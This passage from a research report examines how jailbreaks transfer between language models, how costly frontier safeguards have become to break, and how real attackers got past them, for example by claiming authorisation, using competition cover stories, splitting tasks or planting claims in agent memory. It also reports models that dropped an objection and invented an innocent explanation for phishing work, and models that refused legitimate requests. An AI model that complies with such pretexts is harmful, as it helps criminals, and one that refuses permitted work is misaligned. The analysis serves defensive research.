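The rise in transfer also didn't closely follow the rise in similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer of each model. In the later talk, Angell said the mechanism was still unknown.

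### Do the models need the same internals?

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that models trained on similar data with similar goals learn to give similar outputs, even when their internals are arranged differently. A jailbreak made of ordinary text can then work on more than one of them.

They prove this for a simple case. Let $\phi(x)$ be the internal numbers that a model computes for an input $x$, and let the model's output be $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. A second model can transform those numbers with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjust its weights to compensate. It gives exactly the same output:

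$$(Q^{\top}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Any change to the input text therefore has the same effect on both models. But if an attacker could add the same $\delta$ directly to each model's internal numbers, the first model's output would change by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$, which are usually different.

Real models behaved much as the proof predicts. When Gupta and colleagues attacked models' internals directly, the attacks almost never worked on independently developed models. They often worked between variants that the researchers had made by training one Llama model further on different data. Public collections consist of text, so this limit on transfer doesn't apply to them.

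The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. The similarity measure that Angell and colleagues used depends only on which prompts a model places near one another, so rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change it. If $Q$ is a rotation, the two models in the proof have a similarity of 1. Text jailbreaks may transfer between models that group inputs in the same way, even if their internal numbers differ.

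Different jailbreaks may also exploit the same weakness within a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a pattern of internal activity from one type of jailbreak and used it to make other, very differently worded types less effective. If two models share such a weakness, many kinds of jailbreak could transfer between them.

### What if two models share only their training data?

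If shared training data were enough to explain transfer, two models trained separately on the same data should have the same weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* tests this with 150 models of one billion parameters each. The researchers chose and filtered the pretraining text in 25 different ways, called data recipes. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before safety training, in which a model learns to predict text.

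Each recipe had three models from separate pretraining runs, which differed in their random starting values and data order. Two copies of each model then went through the same later training, including safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. This produced two finished models from each of 75 pretraining runs.

Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the share of coherent answers that were not refusals, and then measured how closely these shares matched between every two models. With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would make even identical models look slightly different, so they corrected each correlation $r$:

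$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistent each model's results are with themselves. If both are 0.95 and the raw correlation is also 0.95, the corrected correlation is 1.

| Result | Same pretraining run | Different runs, same data recipe | Different data recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the models' weaknesses | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
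| Effect that the first model's most effective tenth of prompts keeps on the second | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Prompts that work at least 90% of the time on the first model and also do so on the second | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Based on the squared correlations, one model's results account for about 97% of the variation in another's if they share a pretraining run, 66% if they share only a data recipe, and 61% if they share neither. The three cases ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes, and the gap between shared and separate runs also appeared in smaller models of 150 million and 300 million parameters.

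Repeating a run didn't fully reproduce its weaknesses. The researchers pretrained one model twice more with the same starting values and the same data in the same order. The average correlation among the original and the two repeats was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for ordinary separate runs on that recipe. The two repeats also used the same kind of hardware and the same software, so they differed only because of tiny variations in how the processors carried out the arithmetic, yet their correlation was only 0.851.

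The correlation between models with different data is still high, at 0.779, partly because some prompts are easy or hard for almost any model. All the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest templates. When the researchers removed the average effect of each template and each request, on the prompts where this was possible, the gap between shared and separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The same templates therefore tend to be strong across models, but how well a particular template works with a particular request varies more from model to model.

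Safety training may explain some of the remaining agreement, because all 150 models learned from the same safety examples. When the researchers replaced those examples with other public data for three base models, the gap between shared and separate runs barely changed, so the gap doesn't depend on one safety dataset. Safety data can still matter, as the earlier results on WildJailbreak show.

The data recipe mattered more for how often jailbreaks worked on a model overall. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in the models' average jailbreak rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the later training examples. A model's average was typically about 3.4 percentage points from the average for its recipe. Two models with the same recipe would therefore typically differ by about five points by chance, so a gap of a few points between two commercial versions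 is weak evidence that their developer's methods got better or worse.

The study's main weakness is its judge, which checked for refusals but not for whether the answers were harmful. It also missed many refusals. By its count, the models complied 53% of the time, but the researchers put the figure at about 28% after checking a sample by hand. Their own labels for four models still showed a gap between shared and separate runs, though it was somewhat smaller.

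### Why can the best template change when most prompts keep working?

Two of the study's results seem to conflict. The researchers ranked 91 attack templates by success rate on each model. Models from separate runs of the same recipe had the same best template in only 27% of pairs. Yet the most effective tenth of prompts kept 93% of its effect from one such model to another.

The first result depends on which template ranks highest, and the second on how well a large group works on average. Suppose ten letters each get the murderer's name for about 90 novels in 100, and switching to a new chatbot changes each score by a few novels at random. All ten letters still work on more than 80 novels. But because their scores were almost tied, the letter that ranked highest before has only about a one in ten chance of doing so again.

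Chance also plays a large part in the study's ranking, because each template's success rate comes from only 5 to 24 prompts. Even when two models shared a pretraining run, the best template stayed the best in only 67% of pairs. The most effective tenth of prompts is a much larger group, with 322 prompts, so gains on some can offset losses on others. The researchers also chose that group using half of the first model's answers and scored it on the other half, so that prompts that succeeded by chance wouldn't inflate its score.

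Rankings sometimes changed even when one template had a clear lead over another. When the lead was 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed in 25% of comparisons between separate runs, but in only 2% of comparisons between models from the same run. Leads of more than 20 points reversed in about 9% of comparisons between separate runs.

An attacker can therefore still expect strong prompts to be worth trying on a newly pretrained model, but has less reason to trust old notes about which to try first. *JailbreakSkill*'s savings came from information about which prompts to try first, so a new pretraining run might reduce the value of an attacker's notes more than the value of the prompts.

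### Why do some jailbreaks fail to transfer?

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute failures to transfer to overfitting. An automated search can fit a jailbreak so closely to one model that the jailbreak depends on details other models don't share.

Researchers removed parts of a prompt one at a time to estimate how much each part influenced the model's reading of the user's intent. In one example, text that GCG had added to a request accounted for 63% of this influence on Llama 2 7B, the model used to search for that text. On Llama 2 13B, its share fell to 35%, and the harmful words regained some of their influence. For a prompt from PAIR, the added text's share fell from 67% to 43%.

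The GCG text was fragile even on the original model. When the researchers swapped its two halves, its share fell from 63% to 40%, so its effect depended on its exact word order. These are single examples, and they measure influence on the model's reading rather than the chance of a refusal. But overfitting would also explain why, in the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, extra computation on a surrogate soon stopped helping against the target.

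This explanation fits the results from the 150 models. A search on one model can exploit details particular to its pretraining run, which are the least likely to carry over to other models. A template that many people have shared because it works for many requests probably depends less on those details, so it should transfer better.

Transfer also depends on the type of jailbreak. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the later version of the study by Angell and colleagues, jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. The researchers think ordinary language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of each model. Part of the difference may arise simply because a model that can't read a cipher can't give a useful answer, whatever its safeguards.

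Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied suffixes, which are strings of nonsense text that an automated search adds to the end of a request, in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. Llama was harder to jailbreak, so jailbreaks that defeat a well-defended model may make better seeds. But Qwen was also easier to jailbreak with its own suffixes, which alone could explain the difference.

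The same researchers studied why some suffixes work on requests other than the one they were made for. For each model, they calculated a refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Suffixes that pushed the model further away from this direction tended to work on more requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. This may help explain why attackers in the bandit study could practise on one topic and succeed on another.

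### Which new versions should weaken a collection most?

Developers can make a new version of a model by training an existing base model further or by pretraining a new one. The results above suggest that a jailbreak collection should keep more of its value after further training than after new pretraining, as long as the developer doesn't train the model to resist those particular jailbreaks.

Two other studies support this. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested attacks on models that they had adapted from publicly released ones. Jailbreaks found on the released version of a model transferred better to its adapted version than jailbreaks found on unrelated models. Gupta and colleagues compared the internals of 13 versions of one Llama model, made by training it further on three datasets. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, every pair of versions scored above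 0.9, while independently developed models scored below 0.05.

None of these studies compared successive commercial releases, so this conclusion about versions is an inference. The 150 models had only one billion parameters and no external filters. Their later training also used the same examples in a different order, whereas a real update usually adds new examples, which may include jailbreaks the developer has seen. The correlation of 0.984 is therefore probably close to the most an attacker could hope for from an updated model.

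Deliberate blocking can weaken jailbreaks far more than a new pretraining run does. After OpenAI's November 2023 update to GPT-3.5, the best-known community jailbreaks kept only about 15% of their effect, whereas the most effective prompts kept 93% of theirs between separate pretraining runs. The two figures come from very different models and tests, but they suggest that a collection loses most of its usefulness when a developer works to block it.

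Outsiders often don't know whether a new release comes from a new pretraining run, which makes the inference hard to test. A model's pattern of weaknesses might show whether it does. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, results on 50 random prompts were enough, about 98% of the time, to identify which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from. But the later training of the models being matched differed only in the order of the examples, so it's unclear whether the pattern would still be recognisable after a real update.

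## Has breaking the best-defended models become cheaper or more expensive?

Developers can also weaken old jailbreaks by adding safeguards around a model, without changing the model. Finding a new jailbreak now takes much more effort on the topics and systems where developers have invested most. Others remain easy to attack, and in mid-2026 experts were still breaking leading systems within hours.

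### What did the AI Security Institute time?

The clearest evidence that breaking the best-defended models now takes more effort comes from two biological misuse tests by AISI. The expert time needed for a jailbreak rose about 40-fold in six months, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the extra time didn't produce a better one.

AISI did not name the systems, which may come from different developers. Two tests are also too few to establish a trend, because a different expert or a lucky early guess could have considerably changed how long either test took.

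The first time was also short partly because the team could use a public attack. If the first system would have taken three hours to break without it, the comparison between two new jailbreaks would be three hours against seven, little more than double. The fortyfold figure still matters to attackers, who will use a public attack whenever one works.

Measuring an attack by expert hours can also understate the effort involved. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot about a biological weapon. When it refused, they ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. An attack like this may take little expert time but a great deal of computation, which a count of hours leaves out.

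AISI adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because a novice might not be able to use the answer. Its times therefore cover only getting past the safeguards, which is just part of the work of causing harm.

### Which systems became harder to break?

In the December 2025 talk on AISI's tests, Davies also compared topics and developers. The summary published with the talk adds a figure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

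| What differs | Harder case | Easier case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | over 7 hours | 10 minutes | about 40 |
| Type of request, same model | about 5 hours (biological misuse) | about 10 minutes (other harmful content) | about 30 |
| Developer, latest models | about 5 hours | about 30 minutes | about 10 |
| Access to the model | closed | open-weight | about 15 |

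The gap between topics on a single model is almost as large as the rise over six months. Someone who tested only the less protected topics could reasonably have concluded that jailbreaking was as easy as ever. Davies thinks this is why system developers and people posting on social media often seem to disagree about how secure a new model is.

Developers create much of this gap on purpose. A filter for biological misuse doesn't stop other kinds of misuse, and AISI points out that a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to defend without blocking ordinary users. Protection can be uneven even within a topic. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

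Open-weight models are hard to protect because the attacker controls the whole system. Simple techniques can cheaply remove a model's tendency to refuse, and the attacker can turn off any filters. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

An attacker who found a closed model too expensive to break could wait for an open model that was about as capable. In its 2025 report, AISI used outside data to put the gap in ability between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. Strong safeguards on the leading systems therefore give governments and others time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

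AISI found little sign that models become harder to break simply by becoming more capable, which might help them recognise harmful requests more often. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. The $R^2$ was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

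Davies said the trend was positive but far too small to explain a fortyfold rise, and credited developers' targeted investment instead. AISI's examples are new safety training, extra real-time monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. A model's greater ability can even help an attacker, for example if the model understands a language that a weaker filter does not. The comparison is limited because GPQA measures ability only roughly and the competition measured success rates, not the time experts needed.

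### How hard were the 2026 models to break?

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps.

The six-hour figure doesn't show that the time needed fell from the seven hours in the earlier series, because those tests were about biology. It also wasn't measured on the final product, since OpenAI changed the safeguards after the test. AISI couldn't check whether the changes worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

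AISI had similar success with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. But the testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its rules and, immediately, how the filters classified each message. A real attacker has none of this information and would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

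OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 graphics processor. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cyber tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With all the safeguards running, an attacker using the jailbreak could complete 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that figure fell to zero.

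Filters have many chances to stop an attacker during a long task. If a jailbreak gets past the filters at 95% of steps, the steps are independent, and a single block ends the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A jailbreak that usually works on single questions may therefore be almost useless for a long cyberattack. OpenAI gives this as a reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, since an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every step would have to put in rapidly increasing effort.

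Developers can make a particular jailbreak nearly useless once they know about it. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that blocks, in over 99% of cases, a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the model. The filter makes that technique much more expensive to reuse, but the 99% figure doesn't measure the cost of a different jailbreak.

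### What has changed since September 2026?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, resists static jailbreaks much better than earlier models. The table shows the share of static jailbreak attempts each model resisted in OpenAI's tests. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models from the same family.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
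| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker using these jailbreaks for high-risk biological requests would need about 1.1 attempts on average on GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 on Astra. For cyber requests, the averages would be 2.4 on Sol and about 12 on Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) links new safety training techniques to Astra's greater resistance. Some of Luna's improvement may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

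Progress was not steady. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on high-risk biology, and its score of 5.8% seems to conflict with FAR.AI's tests, which found no universal jailbreak for the model. OpenAI may have used stronger jailbreaks or tested the model without its filters. Either way, the table is better evidence of how results changed between models than of how often a jailbreak would work on the public product.

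Old jailbreaks were also of little use against Astra in longer cyber tasks. OpenAI tried previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks, and none led to a successful exploit on its test. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it then added protections against them. Much of this internal testing relied on access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' rules.

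Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This result isn't directly comparable with July's, when outside testers found weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol, because the criteria were different. In July, OpenAI initially checked whether a universal jailbreak produced forbidden answers to several examples. In September, it also considered whether the jailbroken model could still do the task well. OpenAI's account of these tests doesn't give the number of expert hours, so Astra can't be compared with AISI's earlier results by that measure.

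Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. But when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Its resistance to cyber misuse may therefore depend heavily on the filters around it. Anthropic made those filters stricter for the time being, accepting more false alarms.

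There is also evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper: in February 2026, AISI reported an automated method that beat leading filters without human seeds.

### Is a more expensive jailbreak worth more?

More expensive attacks won't necessarily discourage attackers if a successful one gains them more. That gain may be limited, though, because jailbreaks can make a model less competent. A model may have trouble answering a question if it also has to follow a complicated prompt that disguises it.

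Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this loss on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Their 28 jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, expert testers and academic papers. They applied each jailbreak to multiple-choice questions from five sets, mostly about biology and laboratory work, and compared the scores with the same model's scores without one. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without a jailbreak and 40 with one has lost a third of its performance.

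Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average. Many of the jailbreaks encoded the question, and Haiku often failed because it couldn't decode it. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. At that thinking setting, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. An attacker who broke the newer model would therefore get better answers than from an older one with no safeguards to overcome.

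The results may slightly overstate what an attacker would get. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best score, but an attacker without the correct answers might not know which way was best. The losses were larger on tasks that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on GPQA, compared with 12% on the set that relied most on recalling facts.

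Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce a model's performance more. If better safeguards forced attackers to use longer ones, the attackers would spend more time searching for them and get worse answers. But the strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2% in the same setting. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model much less capable.

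Evidence on agents is more mixed. In a preliminary test, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agent task by an average of 40%. But the best jailbreak from OpenAI's search hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. These results are compatible, because the first is an average over several jailbreaks and the second comes from a single strong one, which is all an attacker needs.

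Meanwhile, the models have become more useful to attackers. AISI runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to OpenAI's July figures, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven. If only completed attacks mattered and the jailbreaks preserved each model's abilities, a jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol could take 3.5 times as much work as one for GPT-5.5 and give the same return on that work. AISI's experts needed hours to jailbreak each model, so the return on their time probably rose.

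The potential return from a jailbreak has kept growing. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network without deliberately leaving a way in. Both models broke into the network, which AISI calls its hardest test of this kind so far. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the result shows what a complete jailbreak might be worth, but not what it would cost.

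### How can warm starts save work while costs rise?

The savings from warm starts seem to conflict with AISI's rising times, but they measure different things. The relative saving compares two attackers on the same system, one with seeds and one without:

$$\text{relative saving} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{warm}}}{C_{\text{cold}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{warm}}$ and $C_{\text{cold}}$ are the absolute costs of finding a jailbreak with and without the seeds. Better safeguards can raise both without changing the relative saving.

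Suppose an old system takes two hours to break from a cold start and 30 minutes from a warm one, while a newer system takes 40 hours cold and 10 hours warm. The warm start saves 75% of the time in both cases, but an attacker who uses it still needs 20 times as long to break the newer system. The warm start also saves more hours on the newer system, 30 compared with an hour and a half on the old one.

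The percentage saving could also fall. If the developer of the newer system blocked most of the seeds, a warm start might take 36 hours instead of 10. The seeds would then save only 10% of the time, but those four hours would still be more than they saved on the old system. A public collection can therefore save an attacker more work even when the percentage saving is smaller.

The notes in *JailbreakSkill* helped least on GPT-5.4, which is some evidence that the relative saving is smaller on well-defended models. However, that test stopped after ten calls, so it could not measure any savings that would have appeared only in a longer search.

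AISI's times reflect a warm start. By the December 2025 talk, Davies's team had spent two years testing systems from most of the leading developers and had learned from each one. OpenAI says the private organisations that test its models are also "not starting from scratch for each new model", because they know its rules and safeguards and have improved their attacks over several releases.

This experience is a private warm start. AISI's experts needed seven hours in the later biology test, and they had a large store of techniques, including some they have never published. Someone without that experience would probably need much longer, and might gain far more from a public collection than AISI's experts. The test doesn't show how much more, because AISI did not time newcomers with or without public material.

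Testers' growing experience can also hide a rise in difficulty. If a team becomes twice as fast between two tests and the second system is twice as hard to break, both tests take the same time. Developers may also give testers more information, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, which can hide the rise further. Similar times in 2025 and 2026 are therefore consistent with systems becoming harder for outsiders to break. AISI could check by having its current team find a new jailbreak for an older system.

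## Do real attackers use public jailbreaks?

Some attackers have copied published jailbreaks, but documented cases are rare. Most attackers whose prompts researchers have recovered used simpler methods, such as claiming to have permission. Public collections may therefore help ordinary cybercriminals less than laboratory tests suggest. They could help more on topics with stronger safeguards, where claiming permission is unlikely to be enough.

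### What did attackers type?

The most direct evidence comes from Talos, Cisco's threat research group. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write and run software on a user's computer, leave records of what the user typed. Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) analyses such records from people who were writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations or looking for security flaws. The attackers had exposed the records online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

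Talos found that most of the time, the user claimed to be allowed to do the work and the model complied. In the detective example, the reader would tell the chatbot that they had already finished the novel. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

Some users claimed to own the system they were attacking. Others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. A few also split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces, or saved a claim of authorisation in the agent's memory so that it applied to every later session.

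In one case, an operator planned to email people who had never signed up, and a model objected that this was close to phishing. The operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's website. The model dropped its objection without checking, and made up an innocent explanation for why the names of the address lists pointed to other companies.

Models sometimes kept refusing, but often too late to matter. One repeatedly refused to help a user who appeared to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android TVs, but only after it had written the basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. Another attacker met refusals while looking for flaws in Telegram apps, then switched to an "uncensored" model that complied.

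A jailbreak collection can't save an attacker more effort than the attack would take without it. If an attacker succeeds on the second message by claiming to have permission, a jailbreak prompt can save at most one message.

Talos doesn't say whether anyone copied their wording from a public source. Claiming permission is an obvious idea, so many users probably thought of it themselves, though some may have read about it on a forum. Talos could check for copied text by comparing its logs with a public collection, much as *JailbreakHunter* does with chat logs.

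The analysis also doesn't give the total number of logs or attackers, so we can't tell what share "most" represents. In two of the roughly dozen cases, the recovered files don't show how the attacker persuaded a model to help build the attack tools. Some users may have been telling the truth. At least one appeared to be a legitimate researcher following a bug bounty's rules, and a model that helps such a person has not been jailbroken.

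Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes session logs that the owner of a hacked server saved before cleaning it. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) appears to report the same case.

The security company Sysdig also saw attackers present their requests as competitions or legitimate research. SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) reports that these cover stories left traces in the attack code, such as in passwords and session names. Several independent operators left such traces while attacking five applications. This evidence is a useful check on Talos's result because it doesn't depend on attackers exposing their own logs. The operators may have learned the cover stories from a common source, but the stories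 are simple enough for each operator to have invented them.

### Have attackers copied published prompts?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) provides the clearest case of attackers copying public jailbreaks. It describes the jailbreak attempts observed against Gemini as basic and based on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly reports only a "handful" of these cases.

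In one case, a state-backed hacking group pasted published jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added instructions for some simple code. Gemini wrote a short Python script to convert data from one format to another, but refused to write the same script in a different programming language. The group gained very little from the jailbreak.

Google can report only the attempts it detects, and a well-known prompt is easier to recognise than a new one, so copied prompts may make up a larger share of detected attempts than of all attempts. Google would also be more likely to miss the jailbreaks that worked best.

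Attackers can borrow a technique without copying any text. A later Google Cloud report describes a hacking group, UNC2814, that told Gemini to act as a security expert in an invented scenario to get help finding flaws in devices such as TP-Link's. Giving the model a role is one of the oldest public techniques, so the group could have adapted published work, but it could also have come up with the idea alone.

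DW cites Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, who saw supporters of extremist groups share prompts and links to chatbot conversations. The supporters also discussed how to get the answers they wanted and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Many of the prompts may have been ordinary requests rather than jailbreaks. The supporters were also copying from each other, not necessarily from a research dataset.

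A few dedicated writers, like those Shen and colleagues identified in 2023, can supply jailbreak prompts to a much larger audience on public forums. But a post doesn't show how many readers tried the prompt, or whether they wanted to cause harm or were just curious.

### How did Boko Haram learn to jailbreak?

Attackers can also learn from a teacher. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, studied how the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study drew on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members.

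Members of one faction described repeated visits by foreign trainers between 2023 and 2025. The trainers brought laptops and showed commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session reportedly had 30 to 50 participants. Both main factions set up specialist AI units, which managed accounts on several services and trained other commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up to these units.

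Juelich said in an interview, *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), that operatives linked to the Islamic State continued the training between visits by giving everyday help online. When one model refused a request, members could try another company's model or break the request into smaller parts.

It is unclear where the trainers found their methods. If they took some from public sources, a jailbreak collection could have helped dozens of commanders who had never seen it, and counting only the attackers who download a collection would understate its effect. The trainers could equally have relied on their own experience, in which case removing public collections would have made little difference.

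The study has other limits. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, so members were sometimes recalling events from more than two years before. Their accounts end in mid-2025, and AI companies told Juelich that they had improved their safeguards since then. The study didn't test the methods on newer models or measure how much AI improved the group's abilities. Some requests were general enough that a chatbot might have answered them without a jailbreak.

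### Do criminals buy or steal access instead?

Instead of looking for a jailbreak, an attacker could pay for a model without safeguards. Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde studied 97,895 threads from underground forums, including discussions of such "dark AI" services. According to Particle's *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime*, the services attracted interest but rarely produced working malicious software. Most jailbreaks discussed on the forums soon stopped working, which is consistent with the results of replaying old prompts on new models.

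Forum threads are better evidence of what criminals want than of what they do. A buyer might praise a service without using it in a crime, and a criminal with a reliable supplier has little reason to tell competitors about it. We therefore can't use the number of threads to estimate how many people bought jailbroken access.

Axios reports that some of the people in the Talos logs appeared to be using companies' hacked AI accounts and access keys. A stolen account doesn't get past a model's safeguards, but it makes a warm start less valuable, because someone else pays for the failed attempts and the attacker loses less if the developer closes the account. An attacker with many stolen accounts could run a long, inefficient search that would be too expensive or risky for a paying customer.

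Many attackers may not need a jailbreak. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism reports a pilot test in which almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity. The article also warns about open-weight models that have been modified so that they no longer tend to refuse. These were tests and warnings, not observed attacks, but in Talos's Telegram case an attacker did switch to such a model. A public jailbreak is most useful when the attacker needs a particular closed model and can't get the same help elsewhere.

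### How representative are the known cases?

Recovered logs overrepresent careless attackers, so they would understate the use of jailbreak collections if careful attackers use them more. Suppose that of 1,000 attackers, 900 are careless and never use a collection, while 100 are careful and half of them do. The true share is then 5%. If researchers recover logs from 10% of the careless attackers and 1% of the careful ones, their sample will contain 90 careless attackers and one careful one. On average, 0.5 of those 91 attackers will have used a collection, so the researchers would estimate a share of about 0.5%, roughly a ninth of the true figure.

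Logs could also overstate how common copying is, if careless attackers are more likely to paste in a famous prompt. That makes it more striking that Talos found so little sign of elaborate jailbreaks, even among users who knew little about programming and needed the most help.

The choice of topic probably matters more. The Talos logs concern hacking, spam and fraud, and security professionals make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that this puts models "in a tough spot", because they have to support that work. Developers can be much stricter about biological weapons, so claiming to have permission is less likely to work there. Talos's results are weak evidence about how someone would get past those safeguards, or how useful a published jailbreak would be to them.

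### Which attackers would gain most?

A public collection may not help a novice much. A novice can often get past a weakly protected system by claiming to have permission, and most old prompts fail against a well-protected one. In the bandit study, choosing at random from a list of 70 jailbreaks was barely better than asking directly. A novice who found a recent universal jailbreak could gain a lot from it, but only until the developer blocked it.

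Getting past a model's safeguards also doesn't give an attacker the skill to use its answers. Talos found that novices could build working malicious tools but struggled to improve them. One user had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none of the logins succeeded.

Skilled groups can do more with a jailbreak, but they need public collections less. They can adapt a technique when its original wording stops working, and may already have private methods. A collection might still save them several hours on a difficult system, or show them a technique they had missed. A group with specialist units, like Boko Haram's, could also have a few trained people test new material and pass on whatever works, so the other members don't need to understand it.

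Automated tools probably gain the most from a large collection. A program can try hundreds of seeds, record which ones work and combine them, so a novice doesn't have to know which to choose and an expert saves time. But automation doesn't make a collection effective against every system. FAR.AI's searches failed on two leading models.

Someone still has to build the tool, but coding agents have made that easier. One attacker in the Talos logs, whom Talos rated a novice-to-intermediate developer, used AI to turn public research on a software flaw called React2Shell into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. The attacker had a list of 9,180 targets and collected data from 54 of them. The public material was research and code for exploiting ordinary software, not jailbreaks. An attacker could process a jailbreak collection in much the same way, though Talos doesn't report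 anyone doing so. The attackers with the most to gain from a collection are therefore probably those who can run an automated search but are too inexperienced to have good techniques of their own.

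## Do published jailbreaks help attackers more than defenders?

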